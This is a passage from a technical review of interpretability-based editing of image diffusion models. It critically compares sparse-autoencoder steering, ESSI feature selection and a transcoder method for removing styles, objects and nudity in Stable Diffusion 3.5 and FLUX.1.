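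Xu and colleagues conclude that a feature's relevance to a request and the locality of its effect are separate properties. Contrastive retrieval always increased the target gain, but change in the surroundings fell for 8 of the 15 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 on Nitro, and rose for all 15 on SANA. They attribute this to the difference between what a feature fires on, which the search uses, and what its decoder direction adds to the model's activations.

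Steering strength may also contribute to the pattern. A relevant feature can keep improving the score at strengths where an irrelevant one has stopped helping. The search would then choose a higher strength for the relevant feature, which would change the surroundings more. Researchers would have to compare features at equal gain to separate the two explanations.

The greater damage on SANA is more likely due to its longer run than to the reuse of SAEs from the one-step model. The program intervenes at every step, and each change has more steps in which to spread. Between SANA-Sprint and SANA, outside change rose by 49 percent for one TopK SAE and by the same amount for the dense direction, which uses no SAE, so reusing the SAEs probably wasn't the main cause.

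### How much the mask contributes

Much of the spatial precision in these experiments comes from the mask. On SANA-Sprint, two edits made without an SAE achieved nearly the same gain, but the new prompt changed the surroundings 2.7 times as much as the dense direction did. The dense direction preserved more of the surroundings because it kept the original prompt and acted directly only on the object.

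D-Scope edits every token inside the mask, so a feature that fires only on the target would change the same tokens as one that fires across unrelated parts of the image. The benchmark therefore doesn't test spatial localisation. Testing it would require editing without a mask and scaling the edit at each token by the feature's activation there.

Some of the outside change may be spillover at the edges. SANA-Sprint divides its 1,024-pixel pictures into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each 32 pixels wide, so an edited token at the edge of a dress can extend up to 32 pixels beyond it. The outside score excludes a margin of only 12 pixels. Nitro's tokens are half as wide, which may help explain why the surroundings changed less in its pictures.

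### One judge in three roles

D-Scope uses SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the steering strength and measure the gain. If SigLIP 2 gives pictures with red carpets a higher score for "red dress", the search might choose a feature for red carpets, increase its strength until some carpet appears, and count the result as a success. This is possible because the scored crop is a rectangle around the object, widened by 15 percent on each side, and includes some background. SigLIP 2's mistakes can benefit the dense direction only through the choice of strength and the score, so using SigLIP 2 for all three steps probably favours D-Scope's features.

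LPIPS is the only other metric in the steering benchmark, and it doesn't measure whether the edit succeeded. No person or second model judged these edits. Xu and colleagues did use independent judges in two smaller experiments with the same SAEs.

One experiment tested whether rescaling a single feature could suppress an artistic style. UnlearnCanvas's style classifier recognised only about 10 percent of the styles in pictures from SANA-Sprint and Nitro, so the researchers trained a new classifier for each generator and used the ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably. With the best SAE for each generator, the classifier no longer recognised the targeted style in 53.8 percent of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0 percent of Nitro's. Other styles remained recognisable in 96.4 and 94.9 percent of pictures, respectively.

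As a control, they suppressed the feature for a different style. The classifier then missed the target style in 3.5 and 1.2 percent of pictures, about the same as with no edit, so the effect was specific to the selected feature. But the other style's feature may have been inactive on these pictures, and rescaling an inactive feature changes nothing. The control therefore tests when features are active more than what their directions do.

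The control does help expose general damage. With one L1 SAE on SANA-Sprint, suppressing the right feature removed 89.0 percent of styles, but suppressing the wrong one removed 49.5 percent. Even the best SAEs were inconsistent across styles. On SANA-Sprint, one feature removed the Mosaic style from every picture, while another removed Neon Lines from 2.5 percent. On Nitro, the figures were 32.5 percent for Mosaic and 90.0 percent for Neon Lines. Xu and colleagues chose the best SAEs using the same pictures on which they report results, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

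The other experiment used human labels on 77 pictures to choose a feature for nudity, then tested it on 118 new pictures, including some of swimwear and bare limbs. A nude picture activated the feature more strongly than a non-nude picture 98 percent of the time. The experiment tested only detection, so the feature's accuracy isn't evidence that suppressing it would produce a clean edit.

### Finding features with masks and classifiers

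*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) also starts from the name of a concept, but it finds features by segmenting images instead of matching text with visual centroids. It uses Surkov and colleagues' SAEs for the U-Net model SDXL Turbo. Given a word such as "horse", the segmentation model SAM 3 outlines the horses in generated pictures, and the method ranks features by their importance score inside the outlines. It then searches for the smallest group of features that lets a simple classifier tell horse patches from their surroundings with at least 95 percent of the accuracy it gets with all features.

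ESSI sets the suppression strength using a second classifier, which takes the raw activations as input. It chooses the weakest suppression that leaves this classifier detecting at most 5 percent of the horse patches it detected before. The search generates no new pictures, so finding the features takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's search.

Passing that test at one block doesn't ensure that the horse disappears from the finished picture. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can restore the concept. With the automatic strength, ESSI erased 67.6 percent of objects on average. Choosing the strength by generating and scoring pictures raised this to 82.7 percent. SAeUron erased 93.7 percent with its full search, but kept slightly fewer other objects recognisable, 98.3 percent compared with 99.5 percent for ESSI.

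These results also suggest that Cassano and colleagues erased almost nothing on SDXL Turbo because they edited block up.0.1. When Baker edited down.2.1 instead, both methods erased most objects. The comparison isn't exact, because Baker retrained the classifiers on SDXL Turbo's pictures.

### Removing concepts with a transcoder

An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. A transcoder instead uses sparse features to predict what a layer would output, so it can take that layer's place. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, applied this idea to the layer between the text encoder and the image network, including in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. For input $x$ and original output $y$, their transcoder computes

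$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and training brings $\hat{y}$ close to $y$. Training needs only text and the outputs of this one layer, so it takes about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and removing each further concept takes about a second.

To remove "Van Gogh", the method takes every feature that is active on the words "Van Gogh", up to 32 per token. It pairs each of these with a feature that is active on an empty token and changes the decoder direction of the Van Gogh feature to

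$$d_i' = \frac{z_{\varnothing,\pi(i)}}{z_{t,i}}\, d_{\pi(i)},$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is the feature's activation on the concept, $\pi(i)$ is its partner and $z_{\varnothing,\pi(i)}$ is the partner's activation on the empty token. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the Van Gogh feature fires at 4 and its partner at 2, the new direction is half the partner's. When the feature fires at 4 again, it contributes exactly what its partner contributes to the empty token. The whole name then produces the output for empty text.

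Like the patch replacement of Cassano and colleagues, this method substitutes an ordinary activation instead of pushing the concept far in the opposite direction. But the substitution is exact only when the features fire as strongly as they did when the edit was made. The method also doesn't check whether other concepts use the same features, so the precision of the edit depends on how selective those features are. If a Van Gogh feature also fires on "Monet", the edit also removes part of Monet's contribution.

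In the two diffusion transformers, the layer appears to process a pooled vector that summarises the whole prompt, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck through which all text information must pass. If the prompt's separate tokens bypass the transcoder, they could still convey the concept to the model despite the edit.

The researchers compared the transcoder with UCE and LOCOEDIT on 20 objects and ten styles. LOCOEDIT locates the layers most relevant to a concept and edits their weights. The researchers used LLaVA, a vision-language model, as the judge because UnlearnCanvas's classifier recognised fewer than 6 percent of the styles.

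LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 31.8 percent of FLUX.1's unedited pictures, so making no edit would count as removing the style about 68 percent of the time. The "no edit" rows in the table are calculated from LLaVA's accuracies on unedited pictures. All figures except FID are percentages, and a lower FID means that pictures of other concepts changed less.

| Generator | Method | Styles removed | Other styles retained | Objects removed | Other objects retained | FID |
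|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No edit | 37.9 | 62.1 | 5.7 | 94.3 | – |
| | LOCOEDIT | 41.5 | 59.2 | 37.9 | 85.8 | 54.7 |
| | UCE | 61.8 | 61.9 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 62.3 |
| | Transcoder | 69.6 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 93.0 | 51.9 |
| FLUX.1 | No edit | 68.2 | 31.8 | 4.7 | 95.3 | – |
| | LOCOEDIT | 66.5 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 91.2 | 55.6 |
| | UCE | 67.4 | 34.8 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 58.9 |
| | Transcoder | 88.6 | 36.1 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 51.7 |

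The transcoder's score of 88.6 percent for styles on FLUX.1 is therefore only about 20 points better than doing nothing, and the other two methods show no benefit. The style figures are also uncertain by several points. LLaVA recognised other styles more often in the transcoder's pictures than in unedited ones, which suggests that the tests used different pictures.

The object results are much stronger, because LLaVA recognised about 95 percent of unedited objects. On FLUX.1, the transcoder removed 93.2 percent without losing any other objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed fewer objects than UCE but preserved others far better, so neither method was better overall.

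On FLUX.1, the transcoder also reduced detections of nudity on the I2P prompts from 605 to 153, while FID rose from 21.32 to 22.78. UCE left 173 detections and had an FID of 30.71. The method did less well on styles missing from the transcoder's training data. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it removed 52.6 percent of those styles, compared with 71.2 percent of styles in the training data and about 38 percent with no edit.

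The edit is part of the generator, so a user can't undo it by detaching an SAE, though someone with the original public weights could presumably restore the old layer. Because the transcoder replaces a layer, its approximation errors affect every prompt, including those that contain none of the removed concepts. The FID of about 52 on unrelated pictures reflects both these errors and the effects of the removal. Running the transcoder without removing anything would show how much of the damage comes from the replacement alone.
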